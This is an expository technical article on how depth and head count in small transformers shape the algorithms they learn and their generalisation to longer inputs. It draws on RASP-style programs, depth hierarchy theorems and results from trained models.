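# How the number of layers and attention heads shapes the algorithms small transformers learn on length-generalising tasks

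## Layers, heads, the tasks, and what it means to generalise to longer inputs

The transformer is the neural-network architecture behind today's large language models. It processes a sequence of symbols in a fixed number of stages, called layers, each containing one or more attention heads that operate in parallel. Large models have too many layers and heads for anyone to describe their algorithms fully. Researchers who want a complete description therefore train very small models, often with one to four layers and one to four heads per layer, on tasks such as sorting a list or identifying the more common of two bits. Some of these models still give correct answers on inputs three times as long as any in their training data, and in many such cases researchers have rewritten the whole computation as a program of a few lines. Depth (the number of layers) and head count (the number of heads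 per layer) affect both whether a model generalises to longer inputs and whether its computation can be rewritten this way. The effects of depth and head count are hard to separate, partly because of how a transformer divides up its parameters.

### What one layer does

A transformer's input is a string of tokens from a fixed finite alphabet. In the tasks below, each token is a bit, a letter or a whole number ("14" is one token). The model looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, where $d$ is the model's width. Each position in the string keeps one such vector, which layers change only by adding to it. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the alphabet, and the token with the highest score is the model's prediction of the next one.

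Only attention heads move information between positions. To update position $i$, a head compares the vector $y_i$ with the vector $y_j$ at every position $j \le i$. It has no access to later positions, since otherwise the model could simply read off the token it has to predict. In the notation of Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, the comparison gives a score

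$$a_{i,j} = (K y_j)^{\top} (Q y_i),$$

where $K$ and $Q$ (for "key" and "query") are matrices that the model learns. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head returns a weighted average, with a third learned matrix $V$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{i,j}\, V y_j, \qquad w_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(a_{i,j})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(a_{i,j'})}.$$

When all the scores are equal, an attention head averages over every position so far, as the majority task requires. Copying requires the head to retrieve the contents of a single position, which it does when that position's score is much higher than the others.

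A feed-forward block follows the heads and processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. GPT-2-style models also apply layer normalisation before each block. This subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Layer normalisation is not linear, because the divisor changes from one vector to the next, and this makes the model harder to translate into a program.

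A layer with $H$ heads adds all their outputs to the residual stream at once:

$$Y_i = y_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{head}_h(y_1, \dots, y_i).$$

Every head in the layer receives the same vectors from the previous layer, and the heads' outputs are combined only by adding them together. A head's attention scores therefore can't depend on what another head in the same layer computes, but the scores of a head in the next layer can.

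Suppose a model that is copying a sequence has read 14 23 6 9, then a separator, then 14, and must now produce 23. The standard solution is the induction head, which takes two steps. First, one head records at each position the token just before it, so the position of 23 also holds a record of 14. Then a second head finds the position whose record matches the current token, 14, and copies the token there, 23. The second step uses the records from the first, so in this method it must happen at least one layer later. By contrast, counting the 1s in a string and counting the 0s are independent tasks, so a single layer can do both at the same time.

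### Marking positions

An average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so without some marker of position, a head in the first layer gives the same output for the same collection of earlier tokens in any order. Models with absolute position encodings solve this by adding a learned vector $p_i$ to the input vector of the token at position $i$.

A model that trains on strings of at most 50 symbols, always starting at position 1, never uses the vectors for much later positions, so those vectors still have their random initial values when longer inputs use them at test time. The usual remedy is to start each training string at a random offset $o$ in a longer window. Its $i$-th token then receives $p_{i+o}$, and over many strings every vector gets some training. However, offsets don't increase the distances between tokens. To copy a string of 120 tokens, the model must attend to positions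 about 120 tokens back, and no two tokens in its training data were that far apart.

Huang and colleagues also trained models without position encodings. These models still generalised to longer inputs on majority, but not on copying. The failure on copying is expected, because the first step of an induction head is to find the position immediately to the left.

### The tasks

Most of the evidence on small transformers comes from one family of tasks. The versions below follow *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), which took many of them from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) and from the 2024 framework paper. Xinting Huang is first author of both the 2024 and the 2026 paper, so they are distinguished here by year. BOS marks the beginning of the string, SEP separates the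 question from the answer, and EOS ends the answer in tasks where it can have more than one token.

| Task | What the model must write after SEP | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Majority | the commoner of two bits | BOS 1 1 0 1 0 SEP 1 |
| Most Frequent | the commonest symbol of a larger alphabet | BOS c b a b SEP b |
| Binary Majority Interleave | the majority bit of each of three interleaved strings | BOS 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 SEP 1 0 1 EOS |
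| Count | every number from the first to the second | BOS 14 19 SEP 14 15 16 17 18 19 EOS |
| Unique Copy | the same string; no token occurs twice | BOS 14 23 6 9 SEP 14 23 6 9 EOS |
| Unique Bigram Copy | the same string; no adjacent pair occurs twice | BOS a b a c b SEP a b a c b EOS |
| Unique Reverse | the string backwards; no token occurs twice | BOS 14 23 6 9 SEP 9 6 23 14 EOS |
| Repeat Copy | the same string, over only two symbols | BOS a b b a b SEP a b b a b EOS |
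| Sort | the numbers in ascending order | BOS 14 23 6 9 SEP 6 9 14 23 EOS |
| Parity | 0 if the number of 1s is even, otherwise 1 | BOS 1 0 0 1 0 SEP 0 |

In the Count task, the model is given two numbers, such as 14 and 19, and writes out the numbers from the first to the second. Despite its name, the task doesn't involve tallying how often a symbol occurs, as majority does. Zhou and colleagues give a procedure that works at any length. It outputs the start number if the last token is the separator, stops if the last token equals the end number, and otherwise adds one. Adding one is a lookup from each number token to the next, so the model only needs the start and end numbers from earlier in the string.

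In the interleaved task, the first, fourth and seventh bits belong to the first string, the second, fifth and eighth to the second, and so on. The model therefore has to keep three separate tallies, one for each position modulo three. The copying tasks also increase in difficulty. With unique tokens, the current token alone identifies where to copy from. With unique bigrams, the model needs the last two tokens, and in Repeat Copy no fixed number of recent tokens is enough.

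Names vary between papers. Most Frequent appears as "majority" in the 2024 paper and as "mode" in the 2023 one.

### Training short and testing long

Length generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. In both the 2024 and 2026 papers, the model trains on strings of up to 50 symbols, in freshly generated batches of 64, for at most 30,000 steps. Training stops early once the model answers every test string in that range correctly. The model is then tested on strings of 51 to 100 symbols and of 101 to 150. The alphabet for the number tasks has 150 number tokens so that a list can contain 150 different numbers.

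Task accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model gets every scored token right. This is a strict measure for tasks with long answers. A model that copied each token correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get about 90% of 100-token strings entirely right. At 99% per token, it would get only about 37% right. When Huang and colleagues compared training runs in 2026, they counted a model as length-generalising if its task accuracy exceeded 90% on the longest range, which included inputs up to three times the training length. Meeting this threshold is good evidence that the model has learned something other than a table of short cases, but it does not guarantee that the model would succeed on strings of ten thousand symbols.

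Transformers could generalise to longer inputs because, leaving position encodings aside, a fixed set of weights already defines a function on strings of every length. Weights that implement a correct general method on short strings therefore implement it on long ones. But softmax spreads attention more thinly as the string grows, which can make a head that works on short strings fail on long ones. For example, a head that gives one position a score of 5 and all others a score of 0 puts 75% of its weight on that position in a string of 50, but only 50% in a string of 150. In their 2024 theory, Huang and colleagues multiply all scores by the logarithm of the input length, which counteracts the thinning. Standard GPT-2 code has no such factor, so a trained model has to learn scores large enough to keep attention concentrated at lengths beyond those in its training data.

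### Programs that mirror a transformer

To judge whether a task has a simple general method, we need a way to describe methods that reflects what is simple for a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed a language for this in *Thinking Like Transformers*, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Its values are sequences of the same length as the input, and it has three main kinds of operation. Element-wise operations transform each position separately, as a feed-forward block does. *Select*, which plays the role of attention scores, compares the key at each position with the query at each position and marks the pairs that satisfy a condition. *Aggregate* then averages the values at the marked positions for each query. For example, with keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the condition "key less than query", select marks one key for the first query, two for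 the second and three for the third. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 then gives 10, 15, 20.

RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has none. A transformer's depth fixes how many steps it runs in sequence, whatever the length of the input. We can therefore work out from a RASP program how many layers and heads are enough to run it. Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that computes, for each token, how many distinct tokens share its frequency, and it compiles to two layers and three heads in total. These numbers are upper limits on what the task needs, since another program might use fewer. They also don't establish whether ordinary training would find the solution. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer, two-head transformer on this task, and it reached 99.9% accuracy, but they supervised its attention patterns as well as its answers.

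Dialects of RASP differ mainly in what they leave out. C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, allows a program to ask which symbol stands at a position, to count the earlier positions that have some property, to add, subtract and compare counts, and to combine the results with "and" and "not". Huang and colleagues extended it the same year with two kinds of positional test. A program may look a fixed distance back, as copying requires, or it may ask about position modulo some number, as interleaved majority requires. Plain majority needs neither:

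```
C1(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q1(j)      how many 1s up to position i
C0(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q0(j)      how many 0s up to position i
M(i)  := C1(i) ≥ C0(i)       at least as many 1s as 0s
```

$Q_1(j)$ is true when position $j$ holds a 1. On the string 1 1 0 1 0, the final counts are 3 and 2, so the last line is true and the answer is 1. A tie would also make the last line true, but Binary Majority excludes ties. The program does not use the length of the string.

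Strictly speaking an attention head cannot count, because its weights add up to one and it can only deliver averages. For majority that makes no difference. Take BOS 1 1 0 1 0 and a single head whose scores are all zero. Softmax gives each of the six tokens a weight of 1/6. If the head passes on the identity of each token, its output at the last position is a list of shares: 1/6 for BOS, 3/6 for the symbol 1 and 2/6 for the symbol 0. The output matrix needs only to turn the last two shares into the scores of the two possible answers, and 3/6 beats 2/6. In the actual task the model answers at the SEP token, which joins the average, so the shares become 3/7 and 2/7 with 1/7 each for the two markers. One layer with one head is enough, and the feed-forward block has nothing to do. Most Frequent works the same way with more symbols to compare. (Huang and colleagues write such averages directly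 in D-RASP, the softmax-based dialect into which they translated trained models in 2026.)

The example also shows how a model can use the right method and still fail on long strings. With 25 ones and 24 zeros, the two shares differ by 1/51, or about 0.020. With 75 ones and 74 zeros, they differ by 1/151, or about 0.007. A trained model with a constant bias of 0.01 towards 0 in its output, on the same scale, would pass every test up to length 50 but start to miss the closest cases at around length 100.

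### The length-generalisation conjecture

In 2023 the common view was that transformers generalise poorly to longer inputs, and published results on arithmetic supported it. Zhou and colleagues argued that how well they generalise depends on the task. They defined RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP meant to contain only what a transformer can easily learn. Its variables are small bounded integers, and a program may compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but may not do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving an index to find the middle of the string. They conjectured that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on its training lengths is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at all lengths, the solution must be a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough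 to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on longer inputs.

Their evidence came from seven tasks. They could write a short program for four of them (Count, Mode, Unique Copy and Sort), and models generalised on all four. Models trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect at 100, and models trained to copy up to 40 unique tokens copied 50 without error. They found no simple program for addition, parity or copying with repeated tokens, and models failed to generalise on all three. On addition and parity, accuracy fell to chance on strings only five tokens longer than the longest in training. The third condition also had some support, because the Count model did not generalise when all its training strings were the same length.

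The interventions support the conjecture more strongly than the seven tasks, which were sorted by whether the experimenters could think of a program and would be rather weak evidence alone. The conjecture implies that rewriting a hard task so that a short program exists should produce generalisation, and it did. When the model wrote out the running parity step by step, with labels to help it find its place, most runs that had trained on lengths above 35 were perfectly accurate at length 50. Reversing the digits in addition and adding similar labels had much the same effect. The prediction also held in the other direction. Intermediate steps that look natural to a person but have no short RASP-L program made the mode task harder.

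Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that nobody had proved a link between short programs and generalisation, and that RASP-L lacked a full formal definition, so it was impossible to show that a task falls outside it. Their work with C-RASP addressed both problems and included a proof of generalisation for an idealised learner. A more important limitation for depth and head count is that Zhou and colleagues focused on tasks and kept to a standard architecture. Each line of RASP-L compiles to at most one layer, which suggests that a short program needs few layers, but the conjecture does not predict what happens when a model has more layers or heads than its task needs.

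### Why depth and head count are hard to compare

Training models with different numbers of layers and heads can show which ones generalise, but the results are hard to interpret because changing either number also changes something else about the model.

Adding a layer adds parameters. In GPT-2's layout, a layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights, with four $d \times d$ matrices for attention and the equivalent of eight for the feed-forward block. At width 64, that is roughly 49,000 weights per layer. If a two-layer model beats a one-layer model, the reason may be the extra sequential step or just that the model is twice the size.

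At fixed width, adding heads does not change the number of parameters, but it makes each head narrower because the heads split the $d$ dimensions equally. The models in the 2026 experiments had widths of 16, 64 or 256 and one, two or four heads, so each head had between 4 and 256 dimensions. This may matter little for majority, where a head only has to average. It could matter a good deal for copying, where a head must distinguish 150 number tokens to find the one that matches. If a four-head model fails at copying where a one-head model of the same width succeeds, the narrowness of the heads is at least as plausible a cause as their number. The 2024 theoretical framework avoids this problem by giving every head full $d \times d$ matrices, so adding a head there makes the model strictly larger, which it does not do in the same paper's experiments.

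Some recent theory makes the role of head width explicit. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, asked how long the training strings must be before perfect agreement with a target on all of them guarantees agreement at every length. They studied transformers with limited numerical precision and no position encodings. One of their two bounds contains, for the trained model, a term proportional to

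$$L \, D \, |\mathbb{F}|^{D_h + 1},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width, $D_h$ the width of one head and $|\mathbb{F}|$ the number of distinct values that the arithmetic can represent. Doubling the layers doubles this term. Splitting the same width among more heads shrinks $D_h$, which sits in the exponent. With 256 representable values and a width of 16, the last factor is around $10^{41}$ for one head and $10^{12}$ for four. Nobody should take such numbers as forecasts for models that train on strings of length 50. They are worst-case guarantees, and the other bound, which is the smaller one in some settings, does not involve head width at all. Still, they suggest that extra heads at fixed width might help generalisation simply by limiting what each head can represent, with no need for the task to have parallel parts.

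Holding total heads (the sum over all layers) constant also doesn't isolate the effect of sequential versus parallel attention. Two layers with one head each have the same total as one layer with two heads, but at width 64 the deeper model has twice as many weights in its layers. Widening the shallow model to about 90 dimensions would make the weight counts roughly equal, though each of its two heads would then be 45 dimensions wide, compared with 64 in the deeper model.

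## What additional layers make possible

Theorems can separate the effect of extra layers from that of extra weights by showing that no model with a given number of layers solves a task, however wide the layers are. The main theorems on depth build on a 2024 result by Huang and colleagues, who proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program. Later work established how many layers a C-RASP program needs and how long the training strings must be to identify the right program.

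### An idealised learner

For each length $n$, the learner receives the correct output for every string of up to $n/2$ symbols. It considers all transformers with room for $n$ symbols, keeps those that reproduce all these outputs exactly, and picks one whose complexity score is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible. It does not use gradient descent. The learner generalises if the chosen transformer is also correct on strings with between $n/2$ and $n$ symbols.

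The score, which machine-learning researchers would call a regulariser, is a sum:

$$\mathcal{R} = (L + H) + \text{precision} + \text{rank} + \text{norms} + \sum_{l,h,j} \left| p_1^{\top} K_{l,h}^{\top} Q_{l,h}\, p_j \right|^2$$

$L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. Precision is the number of bits in the weights and attention scores, rank is the largest rank of any value matrix, and norms are the sizes of the weight matrices and embedding vectors. The last term penalises attention that depends on position alone, which discourages a model from accidentally attending across distances absent from its training strings. The expression does not include the model's width.

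Huang and colleagues proved that, for a large class of target functions, the learner's choice is always correct on longer strings too if the training strings are long enough. The class contains every function that a single "limit transformer" can compute at all lengths, including all C-RASP programs. A limit transformer is a mathematical idealisation with unlimited context, whose information about position either repeats periodically or reaches back only a fixed distance. In the proof, a single solution works at every length, so the learner never chooses an algorithm with a higher score than that solution's. Only finitely many algorithms score that low, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training strings are long enough to expose all of these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

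The term $L + H$ helps keep the number of algorithms finite. It counts an extra layer the same as an extra head in every layer, so two layers of one head and one layer of two heads both give 3. The argument doesn't seem to depend on this weighting, and the formula doesn't show that layers and heads are equally complex. The learner also chooses its own depth, whereas an experimenter fixes the depth before training. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a four-layer model on a task that needs one layer.

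The idealisation also differs from ordinary training by adding the logarithmic factor to attention scores and omitting layer normalisation. Standard training does not minimise the score used in the idealisation, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random initialisation keeps its last term small in wide models. The idealised model must also fit every string, which is even further from practice. There are about $10^{15}$ binary strings of length 50, and a run of 30,000 batches of 64 uses fewer than two million strings.

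C-RASP also assumes a fixed finite alphabet, as Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. In Unique Copy, where all the symbols in a string are distinct, an alphabet of 150 symbols allows strings of at most 150 symbols, so there are no longer strings for a guarantee to cover. Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proposed an extension, C\*-RASP, that allows an unbounded alphabet and has a similar guarantee.

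### One layer for each level of counting

C-RASP programs can nest their counts. The majority program counts symbols and compares the totals, so it has depth one. A program for balanced brackets also has to check that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. It counts the positions where they do and requires that count to be zero. Those positions are themselves defined by counts, so the program has depth two.

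*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved that nesting depth and the number of layers match exactly for a particular class of transformers. These transformers have no position encodings, and they round every number to a fixed number of bits, except inside attention, where they leave the two sums in the softmax average unrounded and round only their quotient. If they rounded each attention weight to eight bits after the binary point, any weight below 1/256 would become zero, so a head that averaged over 300 positions would return zero.

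They prove that a C-RASP program of depth $k$ defines a set of strings if and only if a $k$-layer transformer of this class recognises that set, with a BOS token in front of each string.

The construction that turns a program into a transformer uses one layer per level of nesting. Earlier layers mark which positions have each property with zeros and ones. A head that scores all positions equally averages these values, and the feed-forward block turns the result into a new zero or one. Comparisons stay exact at any length because the construction always rounds down, a rule that trained networks don't have. For example, if a string of 999 bits has one fewer 1 than 0s, the average difference including BOS is −1/1000, which rounds down to the nearest negative number the format allows rather than up to zero.

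The translation from transformer to program works because a rounded number can take only finitely many values. Each bit of each activation is therefore a true-or-false property of a position, which a formula can express. An attention score depends on two positions, but the query at one of them has finitely many possible values, so the program can treat each value as a separate case. This leaves only a set of counts inside the attention average, and each layer adds one level of nesting.

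The definition gives each layer a single head, but the result seems to hold for any number. The construction uses only uniform averaging, so one wide head can compute as many averages in parallel as the program needs. In the other direction, the translation could handle each extra head's output in the same way without further nesting. Within this class, extra heads cannot make up for a missing layer.

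### The smallest task that needs two layers

The sets of strings that separate one depth from the next are simple. $L_k$ contains the strings made of $k$ alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. For example, strings in $L_2$ have one or more a's followed by one or more b's, and strings in $L_3$ add another block of a's. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved that, for every $k \geq 1$, $k+1$ layers can recognise $L_{k+1}$ but $k$ layers cannot.

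The smallest case is $L_2$, which contains abb but not bab. Both strings have one a and two b's and end in b. In a single layer without position encodings, each head at the last position computes a weighted average in which a token's weight depends only on that token and the last one. The average is the same for both strings, so the model must give them the same answer. For $L_2$, this argument also holds for ordinary softmax transformers with any width, precision or number of heads.

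With a second level of counting the task becomes easy:

```
A(i)  := #[j ≤ i] Qa(j)            how many a's up to position i
B(i)  := #[j ≤ i] Qb(j)            how many b's up to position i
V(i)  := Qa(i) ∧ B(i) ≥ 1          an a that comes after some b
OK(i) := #[j ≤ i] V(j) = 0 ∧ A(i) ≥ 1 ∧ B(i) ≥ 1
```

| String | b's so far at each position | V at each position | Positions where V is true | Verdict |
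|---|---|---|---|---|
| abb | 0, 1, 2 | no, no, no | 0 | accept |
| bab | 1, 1, 2 | no, yes, no | 1 | reject |

The first layer computes B and marks each position where V is true. The second layer looks for marks anywhere in the string. It can't run in parallel with the first, because the marks don't exist until the first layer has finished.

With position encodings, one layer could tell abb from bab by checking which symbol comes first. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang also proved a hierarchy for models with position encodings, using a different family of languages. They stated that theorem for sinusoidal encodings, RoPE and ALiBi, but not for the learned vectors that GPT-2-style models use.

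### Why no fixed depth is enough

The general proof reduces every case to one in which only the order of symbols matters. A string can be drawn as a path on a grid, with a step right for each a and a step up for each b. The innermost comparisons in a program are linear inequalities in the numbers of a's and b's, so each one divides the grid along a straight line. Because a program has finitely many of them, the grid contains rectangles of any size that no line crosses. Inside such a rectangle, each innermost comparison has a constant truth value.

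Suppose that a program of depth $k$ recognises $L_{k+1}$. We can fix the beginning of the string so that the path arrives at the lower left corner of such a rectangle, and fix the end so that the path leaves from the upper right corner. For strings of this form, constants can replace the innermost comparisons inside the rectangle. Outside it, the values of these comparisons depend only on the position, because the path there is fixed. The program therefore loses one level of nesting. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang place each rectangle against an edge of the last one, so that the fixed beginning gains only one more block each time.

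After $k-1$ rounds the program has depth one, and the part of the string that can still vary contains both symbols. For $k = 2$, the fixed parts might be ab at the start and a at the end. Filling the middle with ba gives abbaa, which has three blocks and belongs to $L_3$. Filling it with ab gives ababa, which has five. A depth-one program cannot distinguish these two strings, so the supposed program does not exist.

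Earlier depth theorems for softmax transformers allowed the weights to change with input length. This theorem covers a single set of weights that must work at every length, so it is more relevant to length generalisation. A shallow model may still do perfectly well up to some finite length, because the proof relies on strings long enough to contain the rectangles.

### The hierarchy in trained models

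Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang tested the prediction by training models of one to ten layers on $L_3$ to $L_{12}$. The models had causal attention and no position encodings. At each position of a string in $L_k$, the model had to predict which symbols could come next, including the end of the string. In effect, it had to determine whether the string so far was already in $L_k$.

This is easier than recognition, because no input string starts wrongly. For $L_3$, the string can end whenever the current symbol is a and at least one b has occurred, and checking this takes a single count. The predicted limit is therefore higher, and $k$ layers should handle $L_{k+2}$ but not $L_{k+3}$.

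Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang used 800 strings for training and 200 for validation, all 201 to 250 symbols long. They tested on 1,000 strings in each of three further length ranges, up to 400 symbols. The block boundaries fell at uniformly random positions. They searched over widths of 256 and 512 and two learning rates, and trained for up to 25 epochs. A string counted as correct only if the prediction was right at every position. The table gives the final accuracies in per cent, in bold where a solution exists according to the theory.

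| Layers | $L_3$ | $L_4$ | $L_5$ | $L_6$ | $L_7$ | $L_8$ | $L_9$ | $L_{10}$ | $L_{11}$ | $L_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **100** | 22 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | **100** | **100** | 51 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | **100** | **100** | **100** | 37 | 20 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | 49 | 52 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
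| 5 | **100** | **100** | **100** | **98** | **100** | 75 | 29 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **95** | 66 | 49 | 11 | 4 |
| 7 | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **95** | 77 | 46 | 21 |
| 8 | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **99** | **96** | 31 | 30 |
| 9 | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **98** | **100** | **98** | **96** | **96** | 27 |
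| 10 | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **93** | **98** | **89** | **62** |

The agreement is close, with accuracy of at least 93% in 53 of the 55 cells where a solution exists and at most 77% in the other 45. Extra weights alone would not explain this pattern well. They might improve accuracy in general, but they would not explain why the jump comes one layer later with each additional block. The search over widths also let shallow models use layers about four times as large, and they still performed poorly.

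The results differ from the predictions in two ways. The clearest failure is $L_{12}$, where ten layers should be enough but the model reached only 62%. A theorem about what weights can express doesn't guarantee that training will find them, and Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang suggest that width, the variety of the data and the difficulty of training deep models may also matter. Models one layer too shallow also often did better than a sharp limit would suggest, with 75% on $L_8$ and 77% on $L_{10}$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out perfect performance at all lengths but doesn't limit accuracy on random strings of a few hundred symbols. The longest test strings were also only 1.6 times as long as the longest training strings, so the experiment is a fairly mild test of length generalisation.

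Adding layers beyond what a task needs did little harm. On $L_3$, which needs one layer, models of every depth up to ten scored perfectly. Scores dropped slightly elsewhere, such as from 96% with nine layers to 89% with ten on $L_{11}$, but differences of that size could easily come from random variation between training runs.

### How long the training strings must be

The 2024 guarantee takes effect beyond some length that it doesn't specify. In 2025, Chen, Ma and Li asked whether that length could be calculated from an upper limit on program size. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen, Ma and Li found bounds on it for depth-one C-RASP programs and for a restricted class of depth-two programs. The depth-one bound is polynomial in the largest constant in the program. For majority, strings of length up to about the square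 of that constant are enough.

Constants matter because two programs with different constants can give the same answer on every string up to a large length. Suppose the right rule is "at least as many a's as b's", and a rival rule multiplies the number of a's by 100 and the number of b's by 99 before comparing them. The rules first differ on strings with 99 a's and 100 b's, so training strings shorter than 199 symbols can't be used to tell which rule a model has learned.

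At depth two, no computable length bound exists. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved this using the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They showed how to write, for any such equation, a depth-two C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution. If a length bound were computable, one could decide whether the equation has a solution by testing the program on every string up to that length.

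Addition needs only a comparison of counts, and multiplication is where the second level comes in. To encode 2 × 3 = 6, the program accepts the string

```
xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY
```

without the spaces. It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The program requires that at every y the z's exceed the Z's by the number of x's, and that at every Y the z's and Z's are equal. Together with some rules about order, this forces each block to contain as many z's as there are x's. Each condition compares counts, and to check that it holds at every y the program has to count the positions where it fails. One layer cannot do both.

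Chen, Ma and Li's restricted depth-two bound still holds because their programs lack constant offsets, such as "at most four more a's than b's". *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) also gives a bound for two-layer limit transformers, but it guarantees only approximate agreement and grows with the size of the weights.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues speculate that their theorem may explain why trained transformers always fail at some length. The connection seems weak, because the theorem concerns the worst program of a given size and a learner that must identify it perfectly, and the programs in the proof encode arbitrary equations. Trained models also eventually fail on majority, for which a modest computable bound exists.

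A computable bound on the necessary length does exist for one natural part of C-RASP, in which programs may compare counts with constants but not with each other. Such a program can test for at least five a's, but it cannot compute majority. This part of C-RASP corresponds to transformers that also round inside attention. The necessary length is exponential in the size of the program, and no better bound is possible. For example, a program that accepts only the string of exactly $n$ a's takes about $\log n$ symbols to write, but it differs from a program that rejects everything only at length $n$.

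*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the strings needed to tell programs apart are long but repetitive. Such strings can be compressed by writing a thousand copies of ab as "ab, 1000 times", with the number in binary. If two depth-one programs differ, they differ on some string whose compressed form is only polynomially long in the size of the programs. The same holds for programs that compare counts only with constants. The proof translates a program into a machine with counters, removes the loops from one of its successful runs, and shows that putting back a few of them, each repeated many times, is enough for the run to succeed.

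The sufficient number of training strings is therefore exponential in program size, rather than doubly exponential as in the earlier bound. The negative result still holds for depth-two programs in general.

The bounds can also differ greatly between tasks of equal depth. Zetzsche and colleagues compare two tasks that both need only depth one. The first is to check whether a string has more than $k$ a's. Its program stores $k$ in binary, so its size is about $\log k$, and polynomially many samples in $k$ are enough. The second is to check whether the number of a's is even and at most $2k$. The obvious program lists every even number up to $2k$, so its size grows with $k$ and the sample bound grows exponentially. In their experiments, transformers generalised almost perfectly on the first task and failed on the second at moderate $k$. An upper bound cannot prove that the second task needs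 that many samples, but one layer can express the answer, so a lack of layers can't explain the failure.

### Which tasks have a program at all

Some tasks have no C-RASP program of any depth, so adding layers does not help. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides whether a C-RASP program exists for a regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. The procedure starts from the language's syntactic monoid, a finite table of the different effects that a string can have on the machine. It then adds integer counters one at a time to account for this table, and the steps of a later counter may depend on the values of earlier ones. It stops when the counters account for the whole table or when no further counter helps. Its running time is polynomial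 in the size of the table.

One example is a pair of languages on which trained models differed sharply at longer lengths. The first consists of ab and bbaa repeated in any order, and the second of ab and aabb repeated in any order. A first counter tracks the number of a's minus the number of b's. In the first language, this difference is −1 after both b and bba, but the legal next symbols are different. A second counter can separate these cases by adding one when a b brings the difference to −1 and subtracting one when an a does. It is 1 after b and 0 after bba. Checking both counters at every position adds a third level, so a program of depth three recognises the first language.

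In the second language, the difference is 1 both after a and after aab, and adding a second counter does not distinguish these positions. Each pass through ab or aabb must return the second counter to zero, since otherwise its value drifts away from zero on long strings. The middle two symbols of aabb must therefore cancel out, so the counter has the same value after a as after aab.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested GPT-2-style models without position encodings on 125 regular languages. They trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near perfect on languages with a C-RASP program, but on the others it usually collapsed soon after the training length. For each language, they chose the best of many configurations and reported its best training run. The failures are therefore more convincing evidence than the successes, because they occurred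 despite this generous selection. For the same reason, the results can't be used to estimate how often a typical run succeeds or how depth affects its chance of success.

### Where the standard tasks fall

Binary Majority and Most Frequent need only one level of counting, as does Binary Majority Interleave if the program may test positions modulo three, so there is no theoretical reason to add a second layer for any of them. The same is true of Sort when the alphabet is fixed. After writing a number, the model needs only the smallest larger number that has occurred at least once, and it can check each candidate with a count. Count works similarly, because the model can keep adding one until no larger number has occurred. There is a theoretical reason to add a second layer for copying, because the induction head first has to record each token's left neighbour.

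Parity has no C-RASP program at any depth, so the theory predicts that adding layers will not make models generalise on it.

A trained model may use more than one layer even on a task with low nesting depth. Programs of depth one are also programs of depth two, and a deeper model can pass the majority counts through its later layers unchanged. The idealised learner's score penalises this by adding one for every surplus layer. Ordinary training fixes the number of layers and has no such penalty, so gradient descent may leave a second layer idle on majority or spread the computation across both.

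## What additional heads make possible, and when they can replace a layer

A head returns a weighted average that can include many features of the tokens, but it applies the same weights to every feature. A second head in the same layer adds another average with its own weights, which helps when different parts of the answer require different weights.

### One average or several

Most Frequent needs only one head, however large the alphabet. As with majority, one uniform average gives each symbol's share of the string. An alphabet of 26 letters takes 26 dimensions in the value vectors but only one set of attention weights.

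In GPT-2's layout, a model may still use several heads on this task because each head is narrow. At width 64 with four heads, each head returns only 16 numbers, too few for 26 separate shares. Two heads could each average over the whole string and return half the histogram. Removing either head would then damage the model, even though both compute the same kind of average.

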